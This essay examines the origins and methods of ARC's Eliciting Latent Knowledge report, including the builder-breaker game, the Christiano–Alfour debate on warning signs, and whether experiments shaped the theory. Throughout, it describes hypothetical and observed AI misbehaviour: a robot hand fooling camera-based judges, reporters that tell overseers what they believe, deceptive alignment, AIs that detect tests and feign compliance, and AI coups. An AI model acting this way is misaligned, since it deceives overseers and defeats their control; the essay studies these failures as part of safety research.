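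Some people also doubted the method because the models in its stories are unrealistic. Christiano gave much the same defense as the ELK report gives for its Bayes nets, and added that he had seen no alignment scheme that works *because* a model is complicated. He thought it more likely that a scheme would work for simple reasoning and fail for complex reasoning. If so, surviving all the simple cases does not show that a strategy will work in complex ones.

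### Whether the game gives feedback

Yudkowsky had defended a related practice in 2015, in Arbital's *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties*. The article argues that some AI systems will behave well until they pass a certain level of ability and then behave badly. In some cases the AI forms no bad intention beforehand, so even people who could read its thoughts would find no sign of the problem. The article concludes that researchers have to foresee such problems, because by the time anyone observes them it may be too late. Yudkowsky expected critics to object that this work was too pessimistic, or that it was out of touch with reality and would produce only bad ideas. His main reply was that people are far too optimistic about the problem, and that humanity could hardly avoid disaster without better foresight.

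That reply addresses the charge of pessimism but not the charge of being out of touch. Arbital also concedes that researchers often have no explicit model of the problems they foresee. For instance, nobody had clearly described a level of ability at which a poor understanding of self-referential reasoning would lead to catastrophe. Such a description would help show that the problem was critical and what exactly it was. The builder-breaker game improves on this by requiring the breaker to provide one. Christiano and colleagues mention other differences. They are more interested in the day-to-day process of research than in its underlying philosophy, are more open to strange counterexamples, and do not claim that their method is necessary for aligning powerful AI.

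In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski describes the game as mostly the ordinary method of philosophy, but thinks that writing it down made some things clearer. He sees it as cooperative, since both players explore the same space of proposals and each guards against a different kind of error. On this view, a breaker who says that an AI might seize control of its own reward signal means that rewards alone can't rule this out, though people often mistake the claim for a prediction.

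Demski also thinks the game doesn't have to be about the worst case. A builder can argue that a plan will *probably* work, in which case the probability of a counterexample matters. Suppose the plan needs at least one of several coin flips to come up heads, and the breaker objects that they could all be tails. With ten coins, the chance of that is one in 1,024, which may be too high if the outcome would be catastrophic. With billions of coins, the chance is small enough to ignore. Demski expects a good game to become more formal as it goes on. A fussy technical objection is therefore encouraging, because a breaker who thought the whole idea was doomed should have given a simpler counterexample.

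A commenter called TurnTrout thought the game could lead researchers astray, because each counterexample makes them assume that some speculative danger is real, and after enough rounds they are exploring a tiny, contorted part of the space of solutions. In TurnTrout's example, a network first learns by imitating a large amount of data and then receives rewards for approaching diamonds. A breaker will say that the network might model the process that gives out the rewards and pursue that instead. Players then tend to give up on simple reward training and look for something elaborate. TurnTrout conjectured that a network at this stage would not model its own training in detail, so early rewards might reinforce decisions based on its concept of a diamond. Researchers could investigate this by examining which concepts the network uses in its decisions and how the rewards change them.

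Demski answered that the rules already allow for this. The builder can reply that a danger is unlikely, and if the breaker has exposed a testable assumption, the builder can test it next. TurnTrout accepted that the criticism applied to the game as people usually seemed to play it.

A commenter on Xu's essay raised a different worry, about its advice that theorists keep a specific goal in view and expect concrete progress within days or weeks. Darwin spent five years on the *Beagle* more or less for fun, and Faraday did many of his experiments on electricity because they seemed interesting. These examples hardly refute Xu, who had presented the advice as one way to do one type of research. But the comment does identify an advantage of experiments, which can produce results nobody was looking for, whereas a breaker in the game can only use cases that somebody has imagined.

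Demski admitted to a bias against empirical tests because it is hard to generalize confidently from today's systems to much more capable ones. Demski compared it to judging the land over the next hill by checking only this side. ARC's published rounds show the same preference. Several depend on quantities that someone could at least have started measuring in existing networks, such as how complicated a translation needs to be, but the builder never asks for a measurement.

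## What ELK owed to experiments with models

Christiano did not know machine learning only from paper. He spent four years at OpenAI, where, according to TIME, he was one of the principal architects of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way to train AI systems on people's judgments of their behavior. Experiments may therefore have shaped ELK even though its authors ran none for the report. Such a debt could take four forms, which would leave different traces:

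- *A prompting result.* Somebody sees a model do something unexpected, and the question grows out of that. The result should then be older than the question, and the people who asked the question should probably mention it.
- *Background knowledge.* The authors know how engineers train models and what usually happens, and they state the problem in those terms.
- *A step in the argument.* The argument relies on a finding about models and would be weaker if the finding were false.
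- *A test that changes the problem.* Somebody tries an idea on a model, and researchers restate the problem because of what happened.

ELK owed a lot to background knowledge, and its argument relies in one place on a loose observation about existing networks. But the record doesn't show that experiments with models prompted the question or changed it before the report came out.

### Christiano's timeline

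Christiano gave the fullest account of where the ideas came from in a comment under *My research methodology*, replying to Rohin Shah. The account starts in about 2016, with the translation example and his hope that amplification could do the learning itself. Around the same time, he began to think that amplification could at best supply an "enlightened prior", a well-considered starting point for learning from evidence.

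Christiano also dates his move to more applied work to 2016, although he did not join OpenAI until 2017. He says this move is much of the reason his views stopped changing so quickly. Until mid-2017 he still thought something like amplification might work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he had decided it needed "more fundamental extra ingredients" and was discussing this with colleagues, mainly Geoffrey Irving.

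He remembers his views changing more slowly in the years when he did the most applied work, which suggests that experiments weren't driving the theory. This isn't conclusive, since he also had less time for theory in those years. But when he explains what eventually made the problem clearer to him, he mentions working through many imagined examples. One was implicit extortion, in which somebody harms an AI whenever it fails to do what they want, without ever stating a threat, until it learns to comply. This work led to his 2019 post on universality. He says that the later posts largely made public what he already thought.

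Disappointing results don't seem to have changed Christiano's mind. The amplification experiments he and his colleagues published in 2018 went well, but by early that year he had concluded that amplification was missing something. Irving, who worked on the same team, was probably never as worried. Christiano attributes this partly to a difference in method, since he was looking at the worst case while Irving wanted something good enough to work in practice. If that is right, they could have disagreed about the problem even if they interpreted every experiment the same way.

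In the same comment, Christiano says his story is "definitely not" that he was returning to theory because he now believed the algorithms weren't ready. That rules out the most obvious way an experiment could have influenced him, which is that he tried amplification on real models, saw it fall short and went back to theory. Experiments could still have influenced him in other ways.

Christiano's other accounts fit this. In *AMA*, an online question session he held in April 2021, he wrote that he left OpenAI largely because he wanted to work on more conceptual questions. He had always more or less expected to return to them, and would probably have left sooner if he had not ended up managing the alignment team after Irving left. He added that many of the people he talked to at OpenAI were also leaving, which gave him less reason to stay. He later told TIME that he had trained as a theorist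 and had done experimental work partly because there was so little of it in alignment and he could help get it started.

A participant in the question session asked Christiano which work he was most proud of, and he named two candidates. One was making learning from human feedback more practical, his best-known experimental work. The other was a "theoretical sequence" that began with early ideas about oversight, went on to amplification and its limits, and ended with his research project at the time, which produced the ELK report.

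Most of this account comes from one man's memory of his own thinking, and people are often wrong about where their ideas came from. But he had no obvious reason to play down experiments he was proud of.

### The hand that seemed to grasp

One of those experiments resembles the SmartVault closely enough to suggest a connection. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without giving them a score.

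OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that Christiano co-wrote, explains the procedure. The agent starts by acting at random. From time to time a person watches two short clips of its behavior and picks the one closer to the goal. The system looks for a reward function that best explains these choices, and the agent learns by trial and error to earn as much of that reward as it can. The person then compares more clips, mostly ones where the system is unsure which is better. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons. The comparisons took less than an hour of the person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience.

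Another simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The team dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

As with the vault, people judged the robot hand through a camera, and training produced a behavior that looked right but wasn't. Christiano certainly knew about the case, but neither the ELK report nor his essay *My research methodology* mentions it. The essay's first example is an AI that learns from people's judgments of video and ends up deceiving the cameras. Christiano writes there that he doesn't know if or when this would happen, and he defends the story as plausible by saying that it contradicts nothing he knows about the world. It is hard to explain why he left out the robot hand there if he had taken the idea from it or thought of it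 as evidence.

The dates also suggest that ELK owed little to experiments with models. In 2015, Soares wrote about an agent that puts a photograph in front of its camera, and Christiano was discussing the translation example by about 2016. Christiano's account to TIME suggests that theory partly led to the experiments. He had been thinking about what a solution to alignment might look like, and learning from human feedback stood out as "a very early and natural step". He also credited earlier researchers, especially in robotics, who had worked on learning goals from people.

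The case also lacks an essential part of ELK, a predictor that knows what happened. It shows that people can reward the wrong behavior when they judge by video, but not that the robot knew it wasn't holding the object. Trial and error could have produced the same behavior simply because some hand positions earned more reward than others.

Even the remedy addressed a different problem from ELK. Adding the white lines was much like adding a second camera to the vault, and it worked because people could see what had gone wrong and knew what would help.

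### Debates between people

Beth Barnes's research on debate more plausibly influenced the theory, though it tested people rather than trained models. It revealed *obfuscated arguments*, which have so many steps that neither side can find the faulty step.

Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong (the numbers are invented). The honest debater is sure that the conclusion is false, but each step looks about 99.9% likely to be right, so she can't identify the wrong one. The judge sees an argument in which every step seems fine and an opponent who objects but can't say where the mistake is. This violates debate's assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

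In his comment to Shah, Christiano writes that amplification and debate probably can't work with very large trees of subquestions, even if the trained model could memorize them, because of the kind of issue in Barnes's report. Her research therefore helped rule out one way around the difficulty that he later hoped imitative generalization would solve. It can't have started his doubts, though, because he had them by early 2018, and Irving and colleagues published the debate method only that year.

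Christiano also writes that these issues "should have been obvious in advance", but that there were too many possibly broken things to give each the attention it deserved. He may be right that a theorist could have found the problem, though many findings look obvious afterwards. In this case, a study with people helped show which of the possible problems mattered.

The ELK report makes little use of Barnes's finding. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues include obfuscated arguments in a list of writings about possible obstacles to debate and amplification. They assume that people have overcome these obstacles, because Christiano thought the most severe difficulties would remain even then. Their argument would therefore have been the same if Barnes had found that debate worked perfectly.

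### Existing systems in the report

Christiano and colleagues refer to real AI systems in several places. Readers can tell whether each reference is an illustration or evidence by asking what the argument would lose without it.

| Reference | How the authors use it | What the argument loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | To imagine a network that predicts well but would be expensive to explain | An example |
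| Large language models | To show that researchers recognize only part of what goes on inside networks | Some support for the claim that a network's concepts may be hard to translate |
| Circuit-level interpretability | As another way to find out what a network knows | A comparison with related research |

The AlphaFold passage is openly hypothetical, since it describes an imagined, more powerful future version. The real AlphaFold shows that a network can predict something useful without explaining it. Nobody had measured whether an explanation would take more resources than a prediction, and the passage presents that comparison only as an intuition.

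The remark about large language models is closer to evidence. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses it to illustrate the "messy" mismatches that most worry its authors. The paper says that language models may think mostly in human concepts that researchers have yet to find, and may also do some of their thinking in quite alien ways. It concludes only that nobody knows enough to be confident.

A similar observation about models matters more in the round about penalizing complex reporters, where it is a step in the argument. Because the breaker can't keep adding layers of physics to the example forever, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also points to existing deep learning models and says it is already plausible that translating their inner workings would be quite complex.

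This step is weak because the ELK report cites no measurement of how complex a translation would be. Researchers may be unable to read most of a network because its concepts are alien, or only because people have not studied it for long enough. Weak evidence was enough here because the breaker only has to show that a case is possible. It would not be enough to support a claim about how often real networks are like this.

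People who knew existing networks well did not necessarily share the worry. Christiano said that one of the main disagreements among safety researchers is about how much "alien" knowledge AI systems will have. In his experience, more experimentally minded people tended to be more optimistic about this. Optimists may be more likely to choose experimental work, but if the worry had come mainly from contact with real models, one would still expect the people with the most contact to worry the most.

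The appendix on interpretability discusses research by Cammarata and others, who try to work out how a network computes its outputs and what intermediate results it uses. In the easiest case, a researcher finds a single neuron that represents whether the diamond is in the room. The researcher can then read that neuron instead of training a reporter, though a reporter trained with a strong preference for simplicity should find it too. But the neuron might instead represent whether a person thinks there is a diamond, so the researcher would have to check how it relates to other neurons.

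The hard cases are when "the diamond is in the room" corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internals, perhaps one more complex than the predictor itself. Researchers can then easily make up an interpretation that contains the structure they hoped to find, so they need some way to decide which interpretation is right. If they could fully define a way to do this, they could also use it to train a reporter, which would be a plausible solution to ELK. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses no finding about any particular network from interpretability research. It uses the research to show that two apparently different approaches face the same difficulty.

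Christiano was willing to use data on other questions. In December 2021, the month the ELK report appeared, Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP. Filan asked why AI systems might take only years, rather than decades, to go from doubling the productivity of human labor to making it obsolete. Christiano pointed to the observed trend that the cost of getting a given result from an AI system halves in roughly a year. But when Filan asked what a failure of alignment would look like, Christiano gave an imaginary example, as the ELK report had with its vault. He described a very rich person whose instructions never lead to anything and who can't find out what is actually happening, which is much the same position as that of the vault's owner.

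### What the authors knew about training

The debt Christiano acknowledges most directly is for background knowledge. When someone in the question session asked how useful his machine learning experience had been for conceptual work, he thought the underlying skills were fairly similar. The main exception was that he had become "a lot better at grounding out theory that is about ML", since he now had more of a sense of which assumptions are reasonable in practice.

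The ELK report uses this kind of knowledge throughout. Engineers often adapt a trained network to a new task by attaching another output, called a *head*, and training further on examples of that task, which they call *fine-tuning*. The reporter is a head of this kind. The builder's proposed penalties extend ones that engineers already use to keep networks simple, such as stopping training early.

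An appendix goes into more detail and describes the predictor as a *variational autoencoder*. This is a standard type of model that summarizes each scene as a list of hidden numbers, $z$. Let $b$ be the footage so far, $a$ the planned actions and $v$ the footage that follows. One part of the model predicts $z$ from $b$ and $a$, giving a distribution $p(z \mid b, a)$. Another works out $z$ after the fact, with $v$ available as well, giving $q(z \mid b, a, v)$. A third part turns $z$ into a video. Training normally maximizes

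$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid b,a,v)}\big[\log p(v \mid z)\big] - D\big(q(z \mid b,a,v) \,\|\, p(z \mid b,a)\big).$$

The expectation is high when the hidden numbers lead to an accurate video. The divergence $D$, the same measure de Blanc used, penalizes any gap between the model's prediction and its later inference about what happened. The reporter then answers questions from $z$. This makes "what the predictor knows" much less vague, because it must be somewhere in a definite list of numbers.

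The pseudocode in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* mistakenly draws $z$ from the prediction, $p$, instead of from $q$. Training then doesn't reward the second part of the model for using the later footage, so the reporter, which learns from that part's output, might never get the information it needs about what happened. The mistake doesn't affect the argument and is easy to correct, but anybody who had run the code would probably have noticed it. The authors evidently knew this type of model well, but they used no results from training one.

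Another appendix of the ELK report uses knowledge of training and then tries to depend on it less. A predictor that forecasts video well must already contain a good model of people. If the same network also learns to answer questions, it seems almost inevitable that the reporter will reuse this model to simulate a person, so the human simulator needs little extra computation. Christiano had this danger in mind when he first wrote about the problem. The report nevertheless focuses on a reporter that builds its own model of people from scratch. A method that prevents reuse would not stop such a reporter, and this case requires fewer assumptions about the predictor.

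Some of the method may also come from practical experience. Christiano listed starting small, putting simple cases first and isolating assumptions among the lessons he had learned about making machine learning work. The builder-breaker game proceeds in much the same way. Theoretical computer scientists also work much like this, so he could have got the approach from either theory or machine learning.

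Experience with machine learning also made him more hopeful. In *My research methodology*, he lists the changes that had made the project seem less hopeless to him than it had ten years earlier, including that his theoretical ideas had come to look practical for real systems. He also notes that modern machine learning consists largely of simple algorithms that look good on paper and scale well in practice, which makes it more plausible that an alignment method could do the same. He is using the results of a whole field as evidence that the search is worthwhile, not as support for any particular claim about reporters.

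### The tests they wanted

ARC's view of the problem changed before the report came out. Christiano and colleagues write that they first thought the main difficulty was finding any loss function that favors the direct translator over the human simulator. After working on penalties, they thought several of their techniques could handle the simplest version of this problem, and they were no longer sure there was one fundamental difficulty rather than many technical ones. The change came from proposals and counterexamples on paper, and they report no test on a model that contributed to it.

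The researchers wanted to run tests. An appendix to "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes what they would do if someone gave them a powerful AI with unrealistically little time to prepare. They would train many reporters, using different penalties and data sources, and treat a plan as problematic if even one reporter reported tampering. A reporter that goes wrong will most likely do so by giving the answer a person would believe, so one alarm that no person would have raised deserves more trust than all the reports that everything is fine. This stops working if the trainers reward reporters for being alarming or for disagreeing with one another.

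In a footnote, they add that with more time they would run experiments to learn when and where each method works. They would also try to break particular proposals by training reporters on weaker data and evaluating those reporters against overseers whose judgments were not used in training.

For the vault, this could mean taking labels from people who know only 20 of the camera's 100 software flaws, then comparing the reporter's answers with those of people who know all 100. A reporter that simulates its labelers would miss tampering that uses any of the other 80 flaws, while a direct translator would report it whenever the predictor had understood it. The test requires a model that knows more than the people who labeled its data, not more than every human, and that seems within reach of the models of 2021. Such experiments came only after the report.

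### ELK without deep learning

The puzzle at the center of ELK does not depend on language models. In 2015, Yudkowsky's strawberry page described a learner that fits the labeler's reactions instead of the fruit. Christiano told TIME that his team began adapting human feedback to language models at about the time OpenAI was training GPT-1, or slightly before. By then he already had the translation example. Someone who had never seen the result of a neural network experiment could have noticed that two reporters may fit the same labels and disagree elsewhere.

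That person would have had trouble writing the rest of the report. Most of its proposals change a training procedure, for example by using a new source of labels, adding a penalty or limiting which parts of the predictor a reporter may read. None of these would make much sense for a program like AIXI, because it isn't trained.

ARC's focus on gradient descent seems to matter more for computing requirements than ARC suggested when it described the focus as mostly a difference of framing. The earlier theory often assumed unlimited computing power, as in Yudkowsky's diamond exercise, so the computation needed to understand a model hardly mattered. With deep learning, developers can train a good predictor with a known amount of computation, and nobody has to understand how it works. Asking for honest answers with about the same amount of computation becomes natural only in this setting.

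## The argument for theory before experiment

Christiano and colleagues could have begun ELK with experiments, at least on their simpler proposals. They began on paper for reasons that they give in several parts of the ELK report, some of which Christiano had already given in *My research methodology*. Together the reasons form an argument with four premises:

1. A method that works on present models may fail soon after models can outdo the people overseeing them, with little warning.
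2. Weaker models will not reliably show this failure, so it is hard to study in advance.
3. A method that fails in a simple imagined case will probably fail in messy real ones too.
4. If some method works in the worst case, looking for it on paper is quicker, because people can reject many methods in the time one experiment takes.

The conclusion is that some alignment work should start with theory. This could be true even if most researchers should be running experiments and none of the premises is certain, because a fair chance of a sudden failure is enough reason for a few people to prepare for one.

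### Failure with little warning

Christiano and colleagues worry that a strategy that works for roughly human-level AI will break down soon afterwards, before anyone has time to develop another. The clearest example is a method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people. It could fail very quickly once the systems become superhuman in a few important areas, and even sooner if AI progress is fast.

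Suppose that overseers can recognize any tampering scheme with up to ten steps. They test models that can plan three, six and then nine steps ahead, and they catch every attempt at tampering. The next model can plan twelve steps ahead, so it may tamper in a way they can't recognize. A method that kept working on stronger models would have given the same first three results, so only someone who had asked what the overseers' limit was would have known to worry.

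In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, calls experiments on AI systems one of the best ways to learn how hard alignment will be. But he worries that some technical challenges could make the problem very difficult to solve by experiment and iteration alone, and this led him to care about "esoteric, embryonic" theory such as ARC's.

MIRI's Nate Soares took a stronger view. Some people had told him they would start worrying if language models had more trouble with ethical questions than with others. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares replies that his view doesn't predict this, and that he doesn't expect much more advance evidence than people already had. He may be right, but his view is hard to check, because a lack of warning wouldn't be evidence for or against it.

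Christiano was less pessimistic about warnings. In December 2022 he debated the question on Slack with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Christiano expected researchers to be able to demonstrate in the lab an AI that behaved well as long as its overseer could correct it, then incapacitated the overseer as soon as it could, with no failed attempts in between. He thought this would persuade the leading AI companies to slow down. He expected a delay of three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and one to two years in his typical bad scenario. Alfour doubted that bad behavior in a lab would persuade anyone, and expected that an AI in the real world would not try anything until it had enough power to succeed.

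If Christiano is right, there may well be a warning, but a year or two is a short time to invent a new kind of method and make it work, so there is still a case for doing some of the thinking early.

Other people doubt that the failure will matter in practice. According to Christiano and colleagues, those who are optimistic about alignment seem to hope either that ELK will be easy, even for extremely intelligent systems, or that developers will only have to train weaker systems, which will then help solve alignment. People could oversee these weaker systems by breaking tasks into pieces. Nobody they had spoken to was content to leave the problem unsolved forever. To illustrate what that would mean, they describe AI systems building a complicated factory in Tanzania, with nobody able to tell whether it will make tiny drones meant to kill everyone.

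A commenter on *My research methodology* pointed out a difficulty with the hope of using weaker systems as helpers. A helper has to be capable enough to judge other AI systems but weak or simple enough that people can be sure it is safe, and there may be no such model. The commenter compared this to the evolution of humans from the first mammal. The first mammal was harmless but useless for the job, humans might be useful but are not harmless, and no creature in between seems to have been both useful and harmless. The commenter admitted that evolution wasn't selecting for that combination, but nobody knows how to train for it either.

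Christiano and colleagues think theoretical work would help even if one of the hopes came true. Experimenters can use it to learn which failures to look for, what else to try when a method starts to break down, and how far to trust methods like debate. If people plan to hand alignment research over to AI systems, doing some of it beforehand would show whether it can be done.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. If that happens, he expects that people could gain months or years of extra time, but not decades. He thinks AI systems would help during that time, but that their conceptual research might still be "slop" that only looks good in the short run. He also thinks people would be too busy with immediate threats to check unfamiliar ideas carefully.

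So even Christiano thinks existing methods will probably not fail in this way. But he estimates the overall chance of an AI takeover at about the same 20–30%, and nobody would ignore a risk that large in an airplane.

### Whether weaker models can show it

The ELK report explains why its authors didn't wait for experiments. Some of the problems that worried them were hard to test in 2021 because models were too weak. They also feared that there might be little time between when such tests became straightforward and when people urgently needed the answer.

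Deception is another reason to start with theory. *Returning to ARC* describes an AI that wants people to deploy it as widely as possible, so it would do whatever made it look aligned in every test. Christiano writes that AI systems already know when people are evaluating them. If training happened to give a capable system such a goal, good test results would reinforce it, and more training might make the system smarter without correcting the goal.

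But Christiano himself made a good case against this premise when he debated Alfour. He said researchers could almost certainly study *reward hacking*, in which an AI earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, in the lab and in advance. He said they could also measure whether a remedy worked, in a way that should carry over to an attempted coup. *Deceptive alignment*, in which an AI behaves well during training only so that it can pursue other goals later, is harder to study, but he thought there was a better than even chance that researchers could study it in the same way if it arises at all.

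He also pointed out that most methods have parts that researchers can test separately. If a method depends on understanding a model's internals, they can check whether they can understand the internals of a harmless model. If it depends on a model being unable to tell an artificial test from real use, they can check whether today's models can tell. He thought that, in general, researchers can look for methods that have no particular reason to break just when failure becomes catastrophic.

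Alfour expected methods to break because models would change when they left the lab. A model that can take notes on the internet, for example, may store some of what it knows there and not in its parameters, where interpretability tools would look for it. Alfour also gave the following story:

- A team of people and supervising AI systems can judge plans that run up to one day into the future.
- A planning AI learns from them to avoid bad plans of that length.
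- The planning AI then gains the ability to plan years ahead.
- It proposes a plan that goes badly after several years, and the team approves it.

Christiano said that "the magic" was in the third step of the story, though he did not call the story wrong. He asked how the planning AI had learned to plan years ahead, since it had no more experience of such plans than its supervisors. In his proposal, the planner and the supervisor are parts of one network and see the same data, so whatever improved one should be available to the other. Alfour suggested that the planner might learn general methods of thinking while acting in the world, then use them to find new methods. Christiano still saw no reason why the supervisor would not benefit too, or why the planner would come to want to kill everyone.

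A builder makes this demand of a breaker, and Alfour did not fully meet it. But Christiano conceded that some failures might not show up in lab experiments. Deceptive alignment might never appear there, and training on human judgments might work well up to the human level and fail only beyond it. Researchers could try to imitate this second case with weaker overseers, but language models learn from the internet what human overseers are like, so they may behave as if people of ordinary ability were watching.

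In a later exchange about such tests, a commenter raised a further difficulty. Researchers might try to trick a model into believing that it could take over, to see whether it tries. If it does nothing, it may be safe, or it may have noticed the trick and be pretending to be fooled.

This premise seems fairly strong for deception but much weaker for the human simulator, the failure at the center of ELK. A human simulator doesn't have to scheme or notice that it is being tested. It can give wrong answers once a model knows more than the people who labeled its data, and researchers can create this gap with ordinary models by choosing labelers who know less.

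### From imagined cases to real networks

ARC's counterexamples mostly concern predictors that do inference in a Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues defend this choice by saying that real networks might sometimes reason like this. They also give two reasons for thinking that a method that fails on such a predictor is unlikely to work on a real one. First, they had tried a number of other simple cases and found similar counterexamples in all of them. Second, they argue that it would be odd for a reporter to be honest about a messy predictor but not about a tidy one, when they can describe exactly what an honest reporter would do in the tidy case.

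A reader of *My research methodology* had the opposite worry, that a solution might work on toy cases but not in practice. Christiano replied that this was a problem for later. He thought that he was still far from an algorithm that worked in every toy case, and that he could make quick progress until he had one. He left open how close that algorithm would be to working in practice, but suspected that its basic form would be right.

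Christiano uses simple cases to reject methods, so he needs to assume only that a method that fails in a simple case will also fail in messy real ones. A reader may reasonably doubt that a method that works in a simple case will also work in messy ones, but that doubt doesn't count against his premise. It would matter only if he used simple cases to approve methods.

To refute the premise, somebody would need a method that works in practice because of something the simple case leaves out. Alex Turner, who comments as TurnTrout, suggested a candidate in the discussion with Abram Demski under *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. The simple case may leave out the order in which a network learns. Early in training, a network learns basic features that help with many examples, as image models learn to detect edges, and later learning builds on these features. This supports his conjecture that early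 rewards would reinforce a network's concept of a diamond rather than a model of its own training.

Demski accepted this for small networks but not for very large ones. He thought a large enough network would, by chance, contain rough versions of both ideas from the start, and training would have to select the right one. Turner objected that this argument would count against any loss function, even a perfect one. He also saw no reason to single out the idea of modeling the training process, since a huge range of motivations would fit the few updates a network receives early on. Demski thought the loss would probably have to depend on the network's internals as well as its outputs.

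Turner's suggestion could well be right for an agent that learns from rewards. It is less promising for ELK, because the reporter starts from a predictor that already has a good model of people.

Messiness could also help. In *My research methodology*, Christiano writes that a bigger and messier model is more likely to have *some* part with a given desirable property, such as a neuron that people can easily understand, but less likely to have that property in *every* part. One readable neuron for "the diamond is in the room" might be enough to protect a particular vault, but ELK as ARC defines it requires a method that gives honest answers to every straightforward question.

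Many machine learning researchers told ARC that they doubted alignment theory gets enough feedback and that its connection to real risks is too tenuous. Christiano and colleagues partly agreed, and expected many of the questions in alignment theory to turn out to be "subtly mis-posed". But they claimed that their own work was closely connected to those risks, because each of their counterexamples traces back to a story about an AI that deliberately and permanently takes power from people.

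Christiano and colleagues illustrate the connection with an imaginary AI called Cakey. Its developers train it to make cakes, which people score from 1 to 10 for deliciousness. Once Cakey is intelligent enough, it stages a coup and sets up a surveillance state that forces everyone to give its cakes a 10 forever. To avoid this, ARC would like to obtain the skills and knowledge Cakey would have acquired, but without training Cakey. People could then use these skills themselves. But the most useful instructions might be something like "run this physics simulation", with no indication of which parts of the simulation are people or whether they are alive. Solving ELK would supply this information. People could then score possible futures by what happens in them, and use the scores to train a safer AI. They believe that much of the difficulty of this plan lies in solving ELK.

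Cakey shows why an honest reporter would be useful if AI systems turn out this way, but it gives doubters no new reason to think that they will. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the connection holds only under their worst-case assumption. Christiano wrote in 2021 that he spent much of his time telling people in machine learning that they should be more scared. In his experience, the trouble was that they didn't believe the arguments, which were mostly weaker versions of Yudkowsky's, and not that he sounded too reassuring.

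One reader, trying to see the ELK report as a mainstream machine learning researcher would, found it unusually well motivated for alignment research. The pseudonymous post *ELK shaving* (2022) was harsher, calling ELK "an incredibly narrow slice in reasoning space". Its title plays on "yak shaving", a programmers' term for an endless series of small tasks that must be done before the real one. A commenter replied that the diagrams are there only to make the discussion concrete, and that most of the report explains why simple strategies fail. The commenter also thought ELK would set an upper limit on how powerful interpretability could ever be, which would be a fairly general result.

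### How much faster paper is

Christiano and colleagues write that they can "test" many training strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement and test one. They also expect the ambitious goal to help, because if the builder-breaker game can be won, aiming to win it rules out most of the places one might otherwise look.

An invented example illustrates both the time that starting with theory could save and its possible drawback. Suppose a single team tries 60 possible strategies in random order. Six would work in practice, and one of those six would also work in the worst case. An experiment takes three months, an argument on paper takes a week, and both always give the right answer.

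| What the team looks for | Time per strategy | Average number tried before success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strategy that works in practice, by experiment | 3 months | 8.7 | 26 months |
| A strategy that works in the worst case, on paper | 1 week | 30.5 | 7 months |

Working on paper, the team is looking for something much rarer and still finds it sooner. But suppose that none of the 60 works in the worst case. After 14 months of work on paper, the team has rejected all of them, including the six that would have worked in practice.

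The premise therefore depends heavily on whether a worst-case solution exists. Christiano put the chance that ELK has one at perhaps 50%, and he listed feasibility among his biggest concerns about his method. His hope rested partly on a pattern he had noticed in theoretical computer science and mathematics, where people surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to understand clearly why they can't. He thought worst-case alignment was more like these problems than like a messy practical one, although it is stated far less precisely. Whether P equals NP is a famous exception, but he noted that researchers have learned a good deal about why even that problem is hard.

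If the search fails, it may at least produce a simple hard case. A commenter compared Christiano's method to that of the computer scientist Nancy Lynch, who alternates between trying to prove that a task is impossible and trying to find an algorithm for it. Lynch advises against working only on the impossibility proof, since the task may turn out to be possible.

The same commenter doubted that working on paper was so fast. Christiano had said that thinking of one story in which an algorithm fails is often easier than working out how the algorithm behaves. The commenter replied that a successful algorithm has to survive every plausible story, and that showing this would probably require understanding its behavior. Christiano agreed that the speed would not last. He said the work goes quickly until it becomes hard to think of more failures, and that he would then put more effort into experiments.

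Turner's complaint that the game drives researchers into a contorted corner of the solution space applies here too. He accepted that anyone who had to choose a plan tomorrow should count every danger at its present probability. But researchers deciding what to work on can still learn more. If they are very unsure whether a danger is real, and an experiment could settle the question, it is premature to reject a simple proposal because of that danger. In the example above, the paper method rejects the six practical strategies because of this kind of danger.

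Another commenter proposed a compromise under *My research methodology*. Christiano's method already lets him add an assumption about the world when every algorithm looks doomed, and the commenter thought alignment researchers were much too reluctant to do so. Suppose an AI has a safety mechanism that works unless the AI badly mispredicts the result of disabling it. Somebody can always tell a story in which the AI makes this mistake. The commenter would assume that the mistake is very unlikely, then check with simulations and real experiments. This approach no longer covers the worst case, but it keeps the speed of working on paper and lets researchers measure the remaining doubt.

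### The charge that ELK misses the hard part

Machine learning researchers thought ARC worried too much about imagined dangers, while some people at or close to MIRI thought it worried too little, or about the wrong thing.

*My research methodology* originally described an AI strategically deceiving people and resisting correction as an extreme and somewhat strange failure. A commenter, probably Yudkowsky, called this "a bizarre way to describe" what he and Christiano agreed was the default result of strongly optimizing for almost anything. Newcomers might conclude that it could happen only if someone added unusual code, when nobody could yet write down a simple scheme that avoided it.

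Christiano changed the sentence but defended the idea. He argued that if opening a compressed file makes a computer record every keystroke and send it to a stranger, something has gone badly wrong, even though careless software allows this by default. People who write the software properly should be able to prevent it, whatever the facts about compression are. Another commenter added that most possible bridge designs would fall down, but real bridges hardly ever collapse on the day they are finished. Someone replied that nobody could yet sketch a design for an aligned AI that would work.

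That answer seems fair. The comparison with software supports the view that the problem is solvable, but not that anyone is close to solving it. Christiano was optimistic mostly because he thought it much more likely than Yudkowsky did that improvised methods would work long enough for early AI systems to change the situation completely.

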